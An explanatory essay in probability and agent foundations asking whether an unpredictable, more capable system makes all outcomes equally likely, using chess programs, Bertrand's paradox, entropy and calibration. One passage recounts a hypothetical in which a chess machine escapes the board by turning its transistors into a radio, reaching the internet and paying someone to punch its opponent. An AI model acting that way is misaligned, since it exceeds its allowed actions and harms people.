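# Does unpredictable behaviour in a capable system make every outcome equally likely?

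## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

People regularly deal with systems that outperform them at some task. A club player faces a chess program, a small investor trades against an automated fund, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to anticipate machines more able than any human. The person usually cannot predict what the system will do next, and some people conclude that all its possible actions, or all their possible outcomes, are equally likely. Whether that follows is a question for probability theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers.

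Two words need keeping apart. An action is a single step the system takes, such as one chess move. An outcome is the state of the world that its steps lead to, such as a won game. With those words in place, the inference runs:

1. The system is more capable than we are.
2. So we cannot predict its actions.
3. So we have no reason to favour any outcome over any other.
4. So all outcomes are equally likely.

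Step 2 is nearly right under certain important conditions. Step 3 replaces "actions" with "outcomes" without justification. Step 4 then applies the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them.

Few people write out all four steps, but one participant in an online debate about AI and human extinction came close. The participant argued that once transformative AI arrives, "all bets are off", so survival deserves no special standing among the hypotheses and humanity has a 50/50 chance. The participant made an exception for anyone who could claim reasonably certain knowledge about superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level. Someone replied that on this argument nobody could make AI safer, or even deliberately make it more dangerous. That seems right, because a figure that comes from ignorance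 alone stays at 50 per cent whatever the engineers build. When challenged, the first participant partly conceded and suggested calling the situation Knightian uncertainty, which means uncertainty that no numerical probability captures. Anyone who accepts that label can't also claim a 50/50 chance, because 50/50 is a numerical probability.

An older version of the argument stops at step 3 and assigns no number. In a 2007 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about a technological "singularity" into three schools. He credited one, the Event Horizon school, to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Its strong claim starts with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. To know where Deep Blue would move, one must play at its level,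 so, the claim goes, the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is "absolutely unpredictable". The argument goes from a premise about the next chess move to a conclusion about the whole future. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis*, a short reference entry on the same idea, accepts the premise but points out that it does not rule out every prediction.

### Three conclusions that get run together

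Step 4 can mean three things. Suppose a chess program has 37 legal moves. If every action is equally likely, each move has a probability of 1/37. If every outcome is equally likely, a win, a draw and a loss each have a probability of 1/3. If the answer to a yes-or-no question ("Will the program win?") has even odds, yes and no each have a probability of 1/2.

One third and one half are already different probabilities for the same win, and treating every move as equally likely conflicts with both once the moves differ in quality. In a position where one move saves the game and the other 36 lose it, equally likely moves give the program a 1/37 chance of escaping, or 2.7 per cent, while even odds on whether it escapes give 50 per cent. The three views are inconsistent with each other, and listing the possibilities another way would change the numbers again. Someone who says "it could do anything,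 so it's fifty-fifty" has picked one of the three without giving a reason.

People who say "fifty-fifty" may also not be stating a probability at all. Surveys that ask people to state a probability in their own words sometimes get suspiciously many answers of 50. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) attributed this to people using the everyday phrase to express not knowing, and treated many of the 50s as something other than a judgement that the event happens half the time. They warned that such answers cause problems for analysts who take them at face value.

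Specialists also use a number to express uncertainty, but a different one. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI laboratory can use a "p(doom)" (a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe) of 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. If ignorance alone determined the figure, the survey respondent and the laboratory researcher should give the same one.

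### Why exact prediction fails

The sound part of the inference is Vinge's Principle, which says that one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do, since doing so would require being as capable. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, supports this with an example from chess. If a weaker player could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, that player could make the same moves and play at least as well as Deep Blue. The weaker player does not play that well, and so cannot predict every move. Programmers who set out to build a superhuman chess player therefore give up the ability to foresee its exact moves unaided.

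A reader of the entry objected that a person could get Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but it doesn't refute the copying argument, because anyone who did the calculation would also play as well as Deep Blue, only extremely slowly. A weaker player has no quicker way to find the exact moves.

The argument rules out only exact prediction of every move. When Deep Blue is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict it with certainty. In other positions, the beginner can at least expect Deep Blue to avoid moves that seem to give away the queen for nothing, though it will occasionally play one because it has found a sacrifice that works.

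Arbital also restricts the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. This excludes noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observed that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too. He added that this exception holds only while the machine is limited to moves on the board. Every game takes place in the real world, which is not a simple closed domain. In his example, a machine gets around the limit by turning its own transistors into a radio, reaching the internet and paying a bystander to punch the opponent.

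The principle also does not work in reverse, from unpredictable to more capable. Yudkowsky noted that a system that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the space of strategies that they handle badly. Being unable to predict a system therefore does not establish step 1.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave the most formal statement of the limit in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He defined unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives. He then argued by contradiction that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. Anyone who could predict them could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

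This is the copying argument without the chessboard, and it has the same limits. It rules out a person always predicting the system, so it shows only that the person sometimes fails. It doesn't establish how often, and would still hold if the person were right nine times in ten. Yampolskiy himself wrote that unpredictability limits how well statistical prediction can do, but does not make better-than-random prediction impossible.

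He also defined the limit to apply "even if we know terminal goals of the system", meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. He pointed out that the developers of Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the game-playing program AlphaZero could not predict particular decisions but could predict that the system would try to win. He was more cautious about systems outside games, because people may know their overall goals only vaguely or not at all. Still, his impossibility result is compatible with knowing a good deal about a system, and step 3 requires the two to be incompatible.

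### Forecasts, entropy and calibration

People's forecasts fall between exact prediction and total ignorance, and comparing them takes some mathematics. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possibility on a list, and the probabilities add up to 1. A uniform distribution gives every possibility the same probability. If a forecaster gave an event probability $p$ and it happens, the surprise in bits is $-\log_2 p$. The surprise is one bit for an event given a probability of 50 per cent, two bits for one given 25 per cent, and zero for one the forecaster thought certain.

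Entropy is the average surprise a forecaster should expect if the distribution is accurate:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For $n$ possibilities, its maximum is $\log_2 n$ bits, which only the uniform distribution reaches. For 37 legal moves, the maximum is $\log_2 37 = 5.21$ bits.

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a probability of $x$ per cent happen $x$ per cent of the time. The uniform forecast is always calibrated. If there are 37 legal moves, it gives each a probability of 1 in 37, and the program plays exactly one of them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that a forecaster who gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent is certain to be well calibrated without knowing any chess.

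A forecast of equal probabilities would be just as well calibrated for a grandmaster, a beginner or a pair of dice, so its calibration is no evidence about the system. That guaranteed calibration may partly explain why equal probabilities feel like the honest answer.

Compare a second forecaster, who knows enough chess to pick out five plausible moves in each position. This forecaster spreads 90 per cent evenly over those five (18 per cent each) and the remaining 10 per cent over the other 32 (about 0.31 per cent each). Suppose the forecast is accurate, so that the program does choose one of the five favoured moves nine times in ten, and within each group favours no move over another. Then this forecaster is calibrated too. A favoured move costs 2.47 bits of surprise and any other move costs 8.32, so the average is

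$$0.9 \times 2.47 + 0.1 \times 8.32 \approx 3.06 \text{ bits.}$$

The uniform forecaster has a loss of 5.21 bits on every move, and the better-informed forecaster's average loss is 2.15 bits lower. Both are calibrated, and neither can predict the program's exact move, but this gap means that on a typical turn the better-informed forecaster gives the move actually played more than four times the probability that the uniform one does.

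The confident forecast beats the uniform one only if the knowledge behind it is real. If the program chose at random among its 37 moves, the confident forecast's penalty would average about 7.5 bits a move, considerably worse than the uniform forecast's 5.21. The two break even when the five favoured moves include the program's choice about 53 per cent of the time. The uniform forecast's penalty stays the same whatever the program does, which makes it a reasonable choice for someone with no usable information about chess. But being unable to name the exact move does not show that a person has no such information.

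Statisticians met the same problem in weather forecasting. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, ran a simulation with 10,000 rounds. In each round the computer drew a number to represent the current state of the atmosphere, then drew the observed weather from a bell curve centred on that number. An ideal forecaster saw the current state and issued the correct bell curve. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same curve every time, with twice the variance, like forecasting tomorrow's temperature from the long-run average. A standard calibration check, which counts how often the observations fall below each percentile of the forecast, came out essentially flat for both forecasters, so it could not distinguish between them.

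A stricter kind of calibration in the same paper does separate them, so the lesson applies to ordinary calibration, not to every refinement of it. Gneiting and colleagues proposed also judging forecasts on sharpness, meaning how concentrated the distribution is, and preferring the sharpest forecast among those that stay calibrated. They studied continuous quantities such as wind speed, but the rule also applies to a list of chess moves, where it favours the 3.06-bit forecast over the uniform one.

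Entropy is also measured over a particular list of possibilities, so high entropy over one list does not imply high entropy over another. Someone who can only assign a probability of 1/37 to each of Deep Blue's possible next moves has 5.21 bits of uncertainty about which one it will play. If the same person is 99 per cent sure that Deep Blue will win, they have 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it will win.

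## When not knowing justifies equal probabilities

Step 4 of the inference relies on the principle of indifference, which is often right. A person about to draw from a shuffled pack has no reason to expect one card more than another, so they give each a probability of 1/52. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, explained why this seems reasonable. Suppose a probability measures how much reason someone has to believe a statement. If they had more reason to believe A than B, they would have a reason to favour A, so someone with no reason to favour either has equal reason to believe both and should give both the same probability. Huemer noted that this argument treats the amount of reason for a belief as a quantity, which is a substantive assumption.

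However, applying the principle requires a list of possibilities, and the argument does not supply one. In one of Huemer's examples, somebody has a playing card in their pocket. If the list has one entry for each card, the four of clubs has a probability of 1/52. But we could instead list the possibilities as a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3. If we then divide fours into clubs and non-clubs, the four of clubs has a probability of 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Hardly anyone is tempted by 1/6, because the second list is so contrived, but it is harder to choose a list when several look equally natural.

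### How the list changes the answer

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known hard case in 1889. He considered an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. He asked for the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- A chord is longer than the side exactly when its midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. If every distance from the centre is equally likely, the probability is 1/2.
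- Put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The three corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is long enough only if its other end lands on the opposite arc. If every point on the circle is equally likely, the probability is 1/3.
- The midpoints of the long chords fill a disc with half the circle's radius, and so a quarter of its area. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

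All three calculations are correct. They differ only in what they treat as equally likely.

The same thing happens with almost no geometry. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, used an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long. If every length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most 1/4 of a square foot, and the factory's cubes have faces of between 0 and 1 square foot, so if every area is equally likely, the probability is 1/4. The cube's volume is at most 1/8 of a cubic foot, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8. We can't treat all three as equally likely at once, because a distribution that is uniform over length is not uniform over area or volume.

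The claim that humanity has a 50/50 chance of surviving transformative AI has this defect, as another participant in the same debate showed by listing the outcomes differently. Take a population of $N$ people. If the outcomes are "humanity survives" and "humanity does not", extinction has a probability of 1/2. If the outcomes are the possible numbers of survivors, from 0 to $N$, extinction is one of $N+1$ outcomes and has a probability of $1/(N+1)$. If instead each person independently has an even chance of surviving, the probability that everyone dies is $2^{-N}$.

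| Population | Survive or not | Equal odds for each number of survivors | A fair coin for each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/11 | 1/1,024 |
| 8 billion | 1/2 | about 1 in 8 billion | a decimal point, then about 2.4 billion zeros |

The coins also turn a claim to know nothing into a strangely exact forecast. With eight billion people, the number of survivors would almost certainly be within a million of four billion.

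The defender of 50/50 replied that an AI that kills a random half of humanity makes little sense, whereas whole species have died out many times. That is a good reason to reject the coins, but it depends on knowledge about how catastrophes work. Anyone who uses it is no longer arguing from ignorance and has to consider what else they know that bears on the question.

### Equal actions usually mean unequal outcomes

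Equal probabilities for a system's actions rarely go together with equal probabilities for outcomes. In an example with two fair dice, the numbers rolled represent the actions and their total represents the outcome. All 36 pairs of numbers are equally likely, but six of them add up to 7, so a total of 7 has a probability of 1/6, while only a pair of ones adds up to 2, so that total has a probability of 1/36.

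If the eleven possible totals of two dice are equally likely, at 1/11 each, then a pair of ones has a probability of 1/11, while the six pairs that make 7 share 1/11 between them, so the pairs are not equally likely. Actions and outcomes can both be equally likely only when the same number of actions leads to each outcome, as when a single die decides between odd and even, with three faces for each.

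The gap widens with more steps. With ten dice, the probability of a total of 35 is about 7.3 per cent, while that of a total of 10 is about 1 in 60 million. So anyone who takes "it could do anything" to mean that every sequence of a system's actions is equally likely would usually have to expect some outcomes far more than others.

### Symmetries of the problem

These examples have led many writers to reject the principle of indifference altogether. The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought this went too far, because physicists had used the principle with great success. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell predicted how the viscosity of a gas depends on its density by treating certain arrangements of molecules as equally possible. The prediction seemed to contradict common sense, but experiments confirmed it.

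In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) agreed that intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable. He proposed comparing whole problems instead of events. If two problems leave a person in the same state of knowledge, the person should assign the same probabilities in both. Jaynes applied this to Bertrand's chord by imagining someone who tosses long straws at a circle on the floor. The problem does not specify the circle's exact size or position, so its answer, if it has one, must stay the same when the circle is a little larger or a little to one side.

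This is enough to pick out one answer. Let $R$ be the circle's radius. Turning the circle changes nothing, so only the distance between the chord's midpoint and the centre matters. A smaller circle with the same centre has to present the same problem on a reduced scale, and Jaynes showed that the probability of a midpoint within distance $r$ of the centre must then be

$$\left(\frac{r}{R}\right)^q$$

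for some positive number $q$. Long chords have midpoints within $R/2$, so the answer to Bertrand's question is $2^{-q}$. Equally likely distances correspond to $q=1$ and give 1/2, while equally likely midpoint positions correspond to $q=2$ and give 1/4. Equally likely endpoints do not fit the formula for any $q$, which eliminates 1/3. Finally, move the circle sideways. A straw that crosses both the old circle and the new one has a different midpoint in each, and the two sets of probabilities agree only if $q=1$. The answer is 1/2.

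Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then stood and tossed broom straws at a five-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction, though Jaynes said that results reported by others would be more convincing.

Jaynes's method has limits even in geometry. It assumes that the straws fall without regard to where the circle is. If someone instead spins a pointer twice at the circle's centre and joins the two points where it stops, the chord will be long a third of the time, whatever the circle's size or position. Scholars still disagree about whether Bertrand asked one question or several. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, classified the proposed solutions by which view they take, and rejected a leading attempt by Marinoff to separate the questions. Jaynes could not solve a similar puzzle about a mixture of water and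 wine that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if every proportion of wine is equally likely, but 1/3 if every ratio of water to wine is. He suspected that the puzzle leaves so much open that no answer could respect all its symmetries.

The method permits equal probabilities for a chess program's moves in a narrow case. Suppose someone knows the program's 37 legal moves only as the numbers 1 to 37, in shuffled order. Swapping two numbers leaves this person with the same problem, so each number should get 1/37. For someone who can see the board and knows the rules, swapping a move that wins a queen with one that loses a queen changes the problem, so the method no longer justifies equal probabilities. Likewise, "humanity survives" and "humanity dies out" are not interchangeable for anyone who understands the words.

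Another difficulty is that a skilled system can make some outcomes more frequent than others even when we have no reason to expect one over another. Jaynes wrote that having no reason to prefer one event to another is "not enough to make them occur equally often". He expected the straws to match his calculation because the person tossing them could not aim well enough to be sure of hitting the circle. He noted that a very precise machine could produce any distribution of chord lengths. Similarly, keeping one feature of a deck's original order through a shuffle takes microscopic control, a skill that Jaynes said people generally regard as dishonest, not impossible. Cheats with that skill will hold the aces more often than they would by chance, even if the other players have no idea which cards are coming. The argument from equal probabilities to equal frequencies depends on a lack of skill,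 but step 1 of the inference is that the system has more skill than we do.

### Which facts explain the others

Huemer proposed a different way to choose the list, which was to assign equal probabilities only at the most explanatorily basic level, that is, to the facts that explain the others. Causes are more basic than their effects, earlier states than later ones, and parts than the wholes they make up.

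In one of his examples, which Smithson discusses, someone draws a marble from a bag that may contain red, blue and green marbles. A lamp will be on if the marble is red and off if it is blue or green. The probability that the lamp is on is 1/2 if its two states are equally likely, but 1/3 if the three colours are. The colour causes the lamp's state, so the colours should get equal probabilities, and the answer is 1/3. In another example, scientists have put an artificial brain into one of 4 million possible physical states, 100,000 of which are painful. Treating pain, pleasure and neither as equally likely gives pain a probability of 1/3. But the brain's physical state explains how it feels, so the physical states should get equal probabilities, and the probability of pain is 2.5 per cent.

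This rule counts against most versions of step 4. A system's actions cause outcomes, and its design and goals cause its actions. Someone who follows Huemer should therefore not start by assigning equal probabilities to outcomes or actions. They would have to start with the possible designs or goals, and whether equal probabilities make sense there is a separate dispute.

The rule gives a sensible answer only if the person using it already knows something about what explains what. For example, a single event could kill a great many people at once, and that event would be more basic than any of the deaths. Someone who overlooked this might give each person a separate 50% chance of surviving, because humanity survives in virtue of particular people surviving. Smithson doubted that the rule solves the cube factory problem at all, and it is hard to see why a cube's length would explain its volume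 and not the reverse.

The choice of list also affects whether anyone can learn from experience, which was Huemer's main concern. Suppose that a process produces either A or B each time, and has produced A 98 times in a row. If every possible sequence of $i$ results has the same probability, $(1/2)^i$, the next result is still A with a probability of exactly 1/2. If instead every possible number of As from 0 to $i$ has the same probability, $1/(i+1)$, the probability that the next result is A is

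$$\frac{1/(i+2)}{1/(i+1)} = \frac{i+1}{i+2},$$

which is 99 per cent after 98 As. These are the same two ways of counting that gave extinction $2^{-N}$ and $1/(N+1)$.

A person who gave equal probabilities to all sequences of wins and losses would therefore see a chess program win 98 games in a row and still offer even odds on the next. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz made the same point with an example of 1,000 ravens, each black or white, of which the first 100 observed are black. If every colouring of the other 900 is equally likely, the probability that all the ravens are black is $2^{-900}$, a decimal point followed by 270 zeros before the first other digit. Giving equal probabilities to the items on the most detailed list commits a person to ignoring the evidence, even though it looks modest.

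Huemer defended the list that allows learning by arguing that the process has some underlying chance of producing A, and that this chance explains the results. Smithson objected that the chance might not be stable. The hypothesis that it was stable until now and has just dropped to zero fits the 98 As exactly as well as the hypothesis that it stays stable. If the two hypotheses start with equal probabilities, the probability that the next result is A is only about 49.5 per cent, even after those As. So moving to a more basic level helps, but the question of what to put on the list comes up again there.

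### Equal probabilities as a safe bet

One can also recommend equal probabilities as a cautious strategy, without claiming that they describe the world. The principle of maximum entropy is to adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that fit what one knows. If one knows only a finite list of possible outcomes, that is the uniform distribution.

Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, explained the maximum-entropy principle as a game. A forecaster announces a distribution, and an opponent then picks the real one, which can be any distribution consistent with the known facts. The more surprising the result is under the forecast, the larger the forecaster's penalty. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst-case average penalty. Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, had described a very similar game with God as the opponent.

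With 37 legal moves and no other knowledge, the uniform forecast is the safest. Any other forecast gives some move a probability below 1/37, and the opponent can make the program play that move every time, which leads to a larger penalty than the uniform forecast ever receives. If the forecaster also knows that the program plays one of five particular moves nine times in ten, maximum entropy gives the better-informed forecast described earlier. Its average penalty stays the same however the program's choices vary among those five moves or among the other 32. The method therefore uses what the forecaster knows, and assigns equal probabilities only among moves that this knowledge doesn't distinguish.

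The probabilities still depend on how the outcomes are listed. Grünwald took three possible results, 1, 2 and 3. Someone who can tell all three apart gives result 1 a probability of 1/3, and someone who can only tell 1 from "2 or 3" gives it 1/2. He compared the situation to a lottery in which every ticket costs the same and offers the same prize. A gambler who knows nothing about the draw and reinvests the proceeds each round does best in the worst case by spreading the money evenly over the tickets, so the share on each depends on which tickets are on sale. In the survival case, the safe share to bet on extinction is 1/2 if the only tickets are "survive" and "die out", and $1/(N+1)$ if there is a ticket for each number of survivors, but neither share is an estimate of how likely extinction is.

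Grünwald suggested thinking of a maximum-entropy distribution as "wrong yet useful". In one of his examples, a forecaster knows that an event's real probability is either 10 per cent or 95 per cent, but not which. The forecast with the smallest worst-case loss is 50 per cent, even though the forecaster knows this is not the real probability. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" about a capable system could defend that answer as a similar hedge, but could not then treat it as the chance that the event will happen.

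The hedge protects against an opponent who picks whatever is worst for the forecaster, but a chess program chooses moves to win the game, not to surprise the people forecasting them. A distribution that is safe when forecasters are penalised for being surprised may also lead to poor decisions when something else is at stake. Grünwald advised against using maximum entropy where the result would still depend on an arbitrary choice.

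### Results that are fixed but too hard to compute

Most of the examples so far involve some ignorance about the world, such as which marble someone drew. But a chess program's next move can be uncertain even to a person who has its complete code, because working it out takes too long. Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because it assumes that reasoners are logically omniscient, meaning that they know every consequence of what they already know. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) studied how a reasoner who isn't logically omniscient could assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. One of their results amounts to a test of when equal probabilities are right.

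Some digits of π are so far along that nobody can compute them before having to bet on them. Each of these digits is fixed, but a sensible reasoner gives about a 10 per cent probability that it is a 7. To explain why, Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives the statement a probability of 10 per cent must buy or sell the share at 10 cents. These prices are acceptable, roughly, if no trader using a strategy that a computer can run efficiently could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard.

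Suppose a reasoner prices shares in an endless series of statements that various distant digits of π are 7s, and one in ten of the statements is true. If the reasoner keeps the price at 5 cents, a trader who buys every share gains an average of 5 cents per share and can do so forever. If the price is 10 cents but the statements in even-numbered places are true more often than the rest, a trader can profit by buying only those. A price of 10 cents is safe if no efficient way of selecting among the statements changes the proportion that are true.

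The formal definition makes this exact. Let $T_i$ be 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Let a selection rule give each statement a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity. The series is pseudorandom with frequency $p$ if

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\sum_{i\le n} w_i T_i}{\sum_{i\le n} w_i} = p$$

for every selection rule that someone could compute efficiently, including rules that make use of the reasoner's own prices. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for such a series, the probability the reasoner gives to statement $n$ on day $n$ gets closer and closer to $p$.

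The theorem does not imply that $p$ is 1/2. For a sufficiently distant digit, nobody can predict whether the answer to "Is this digit a 7?" is yes or no, but the correct probabilities are 10 per cent for yes and 90 per cent for no. The ten digits get equal probabilities only if each also turns up a tenth of the time. So equal probabilities are right when no pattern that the reasoner could find does better and the possibilities occur equally often in the long run.

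The share of true statements does not have to settle at one value. Garrabrant and colleagues described a series made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more statements, in which every statement in a block is true if one hard-to-compute digit is even, and false otherwise. Each new block contains more statements than all earlier blocks combined, so the overall share of true statements keeps swinging. They extended the theorem to such cases by allowing only selection rules that place limited weight on the statements that arrive before the reasoner can check an earlier one. If the digits are hard to predict, the right price is 50 cents. A reasoner with that price could still look badly calibrated for a very long time, because after a block of a billion true statements, nearly everything they had rated at 50 per cent would have turned out true.

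The result describes what happens eventually, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "ultimately impractical", and nobody could run it to forecast a chess program. The two conditions are still useful for identifying claims of equal probabilities that lack support. Failing to predict a single step establishes neither condition, because there may be patterns the observer hasn't looked for and the outcomes could occur with any frequencies. The conditions can't be checked for the survival of humanity, because there is no long series of cases to examine.

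Chess does provide a long series of moves, but they fail the test. A beginner who can't predict Deep Blue's next move can still pick out, with almost no computation, the moves that recapture after its opponent takes a piece. A strong program plays those moves much more often than one time in 37.

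## How moves can be unpredictable and the result predictable

A beginner may expect Deep Blue to recapture a piece, but can't predict its next move in most positions. Step 3 of the inference assumes that the beginner therefore can't predict the result either. In 2008 Yudkowsky described a thought experiment that tests this assumption. An observer plays two opponents and makes exactly the same forecast for each one's next move, but expects to lose to one and beat the other.

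### The champion and the imitator

Yudkowsky took Garry Kasparov as the champion and himself as the observer, a very weak player who played about two games a year. He could still guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the pawn in front of the king's knight, and that Kasparov would not make a move that allowed checkmate on the next turn. With enough patience, a person could turn guesses like these into a probability for every legal move in any position. Yudkowsky supposed that the resulting forecast was calibrated, though not very sharp.

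He then imagined a computer that looks up this forecast on every turn and draws a move from it at random. If the forecast gives a move a 10 per cent probability, the computer plays it 10 per cent of the time. In Arbital's later version, Deep Blue takes Kasparov's place and the imitator is called RandomBlue.

When the observer plays RandomBlue, their forecast for its next move is by construction the same, with the same entropy, as it would be for Deep Blue in that position. But the observer should expect to win. RandomBlue's moves draw only on the observer's own knowledge of chess, and the observer always plays the best move they can see, while RandomBlue plays it only some of the time.

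The better-informed forecast from earlier gave 90 per cent to five plausible moves and 10 per cent to the other 32. Using that forecast, RandomBlue would play one of the 32 on one turn in ten. If every position in a 40-move game were like this one, it would do so four times on average, and at least once in 98.5 per cent of games. If the forecast is accurate, Deep Blue plays one of the 32 just as often, but it does so when it rates that move above the five favourites, whereas RandomBlue picks its move at random. In any one position, the two would choose the same move about 16 per cent of the time.

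One reader objected that if chance makes the imitator play dreadful moves, the forecast must have been wrong to give those moves any probability. This is right about moves that Kasparov would never play, because a forecaster who was sure of that would give them a probability of zero, and the imitator would never play them either. Yudkowsky invited the objection by writing that the imitator would sometimes make moves the real Kasparov never would. But Kasparov would sometimes play most of the moves rated as unlikely. If the forecast is calibrated, he will play the moves rated at 1 per cent about one time in a hundred, whether or not they are good moves when he chooses them.

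Another reader attributed RandomBlue's weakness to its lack of a plan, since two plausible moves in a row may belong to different strategies. Someone replied that most chess programs also carry no strategy from one move to the next, yet they play very well. Unlike RandomBlue, though, those programs have their own standard for judging positions and apply it on every turn, so their successive moves tend to fit together.

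### Good surprises and bad surprises

When Deep Blue makes a move that the observer thought unlikely, the observer should expect the rest of the game to go worse for them than they had thought, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, they should expect to win sooner.

Arbital explains this using Deep Blue, which estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it plays a move that an observer rated poorly, the observer may have overrated their favourite moves or underrated the one it played. Because that move had to beat every alternative, the observer should mostly conclude that they underrated it.

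A calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose Deep Blue could make a move that seems to give away its queen, and the observer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the sacrifice works. Deep Blue plays it whenever it works and, by mistake, one time in a thousand when it doesn't. The observer's forecast for the move is therefore

$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times 0.001 \approx 0.021.$$

If Deep Blue then plays the queen sacrifice, the probability that it works rises to 0.02/0.021, or about 95 per cent. RandomBlue also plays the move with a probability of 2.1 per cent, but it does so whether or not the sacrifice works. When RandomBlue plays it, the sacrifice therefore still has only a 2 per cent chance of working and most likely loses the queen.

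The conclusion depends on how rarely the opponent makes mistakes. If the opponent gave away the queen by accident one time in 50, the same move would leave the observer about 50 per cent sure that the sacrifice works, even if the opponent never missed a sacrifice that worked.

### Why the observer cannot simply add up the moves

There is something odd about these beliefs. A chess game is a sequence of moves, and the rules settle who has won each completed sequence. Someone who has a forecast for every move in every position therefore seems to have a forecast for the result as well. If $g$ is a complete game with moves $m_1, m_2, \ldots, m_T$, then

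$$P(g)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(m_t \mid m_1,\ldots,m_{t-1}),$$

and the opponent's chance of winning is the sum of $P(g)$ over all the games that the opponent wins. The observer's own way of playing is the same against both opponents. So if the observer's forecasts for Deep Blue and RandomBlue agree after every possible sequence of moves, the sums must also agree, and the observer should expect the same result against both.

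A logically omniscient observer would have to accept this conclusion. But such an observer would also know which moves were good in every position, so they would no longer make the same forecast for Deep Blue as for a random imitator of a weak player's guesses. A real observer can't do the sum because there are too many possible games. Arbital attributes the difference between the two predictions to this inability. The observer's beliefs about the result include something that their probabilities for the moves don't.

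The observer could estimate the sum by having a computer play sample games, with its moves drawn from the forecast. The observer would win most of them. That result would be a sound prediction about RandomBlue, but as a prediction about Deep Blue it would mean that a weak amateur usually beats a program that beat the world champion. The observer should trust Deep Blue's record over the sample games. A forecast can be calibrated for every move and still give a badly wrong answer when someone uses it to simulate a whole game.

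### The same structure in twenty turns

In a simpler game, a player chooses left or right on each of 20 turns. Each turn, one option is good, with left and right equally likely, and an observer can't tell which it is. An expert can tell and always picks the good option, while a randomiser flips a coin.

On every turn, the observer assigns probability 1/2 to left and 1/2 to right for both players. The forecasts for the whole game are also identical, since each of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences of lefts and rights is equally likely from either player. Each forecast has 20 bits of entropy, the maximum for 20 two-way choices.

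Now suppose the player wins by making at least 15 good choices. The expert makes 20 and is certain to win. The randomiser's chance is

$$\frac{1}{2^{20}}\sum_{k=15}^{20}\binom{20}{k}=\frac{21{,}700}{1{,}048{,}576}\approx 0.021.$$

The players differ only in how their choices relate to the hidden fact. With the expert, there is a 1/2 probability that left is good and the player picks left, a 1/2 probability that right is good and the player picks right, and no probability of a mistake. With the randomiser, each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Both players pick left with probability 1/2, so a forecast of the choices alone is the same for both.

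Most real players fall in between. If a player picks the good option with probability $q$ on each turn, the correlation between the choice and the hidden fact is $2q-1$. The observer still gives each option a probability of 1/2, whatever $q$ is.

| Chance of a good choice on each turn | Correlation with the hidden fact | Observer's forecast for "left" | Chance of at least 15 good choices |
|---|---|---|---|
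| 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 | 2.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/2 | 12.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 61.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 98.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 100% |

Being right only three times in four raises a player's chance of winning from 2 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Imperfect skill can make the result quite predictable, as long as there are enough turns for it to add up.

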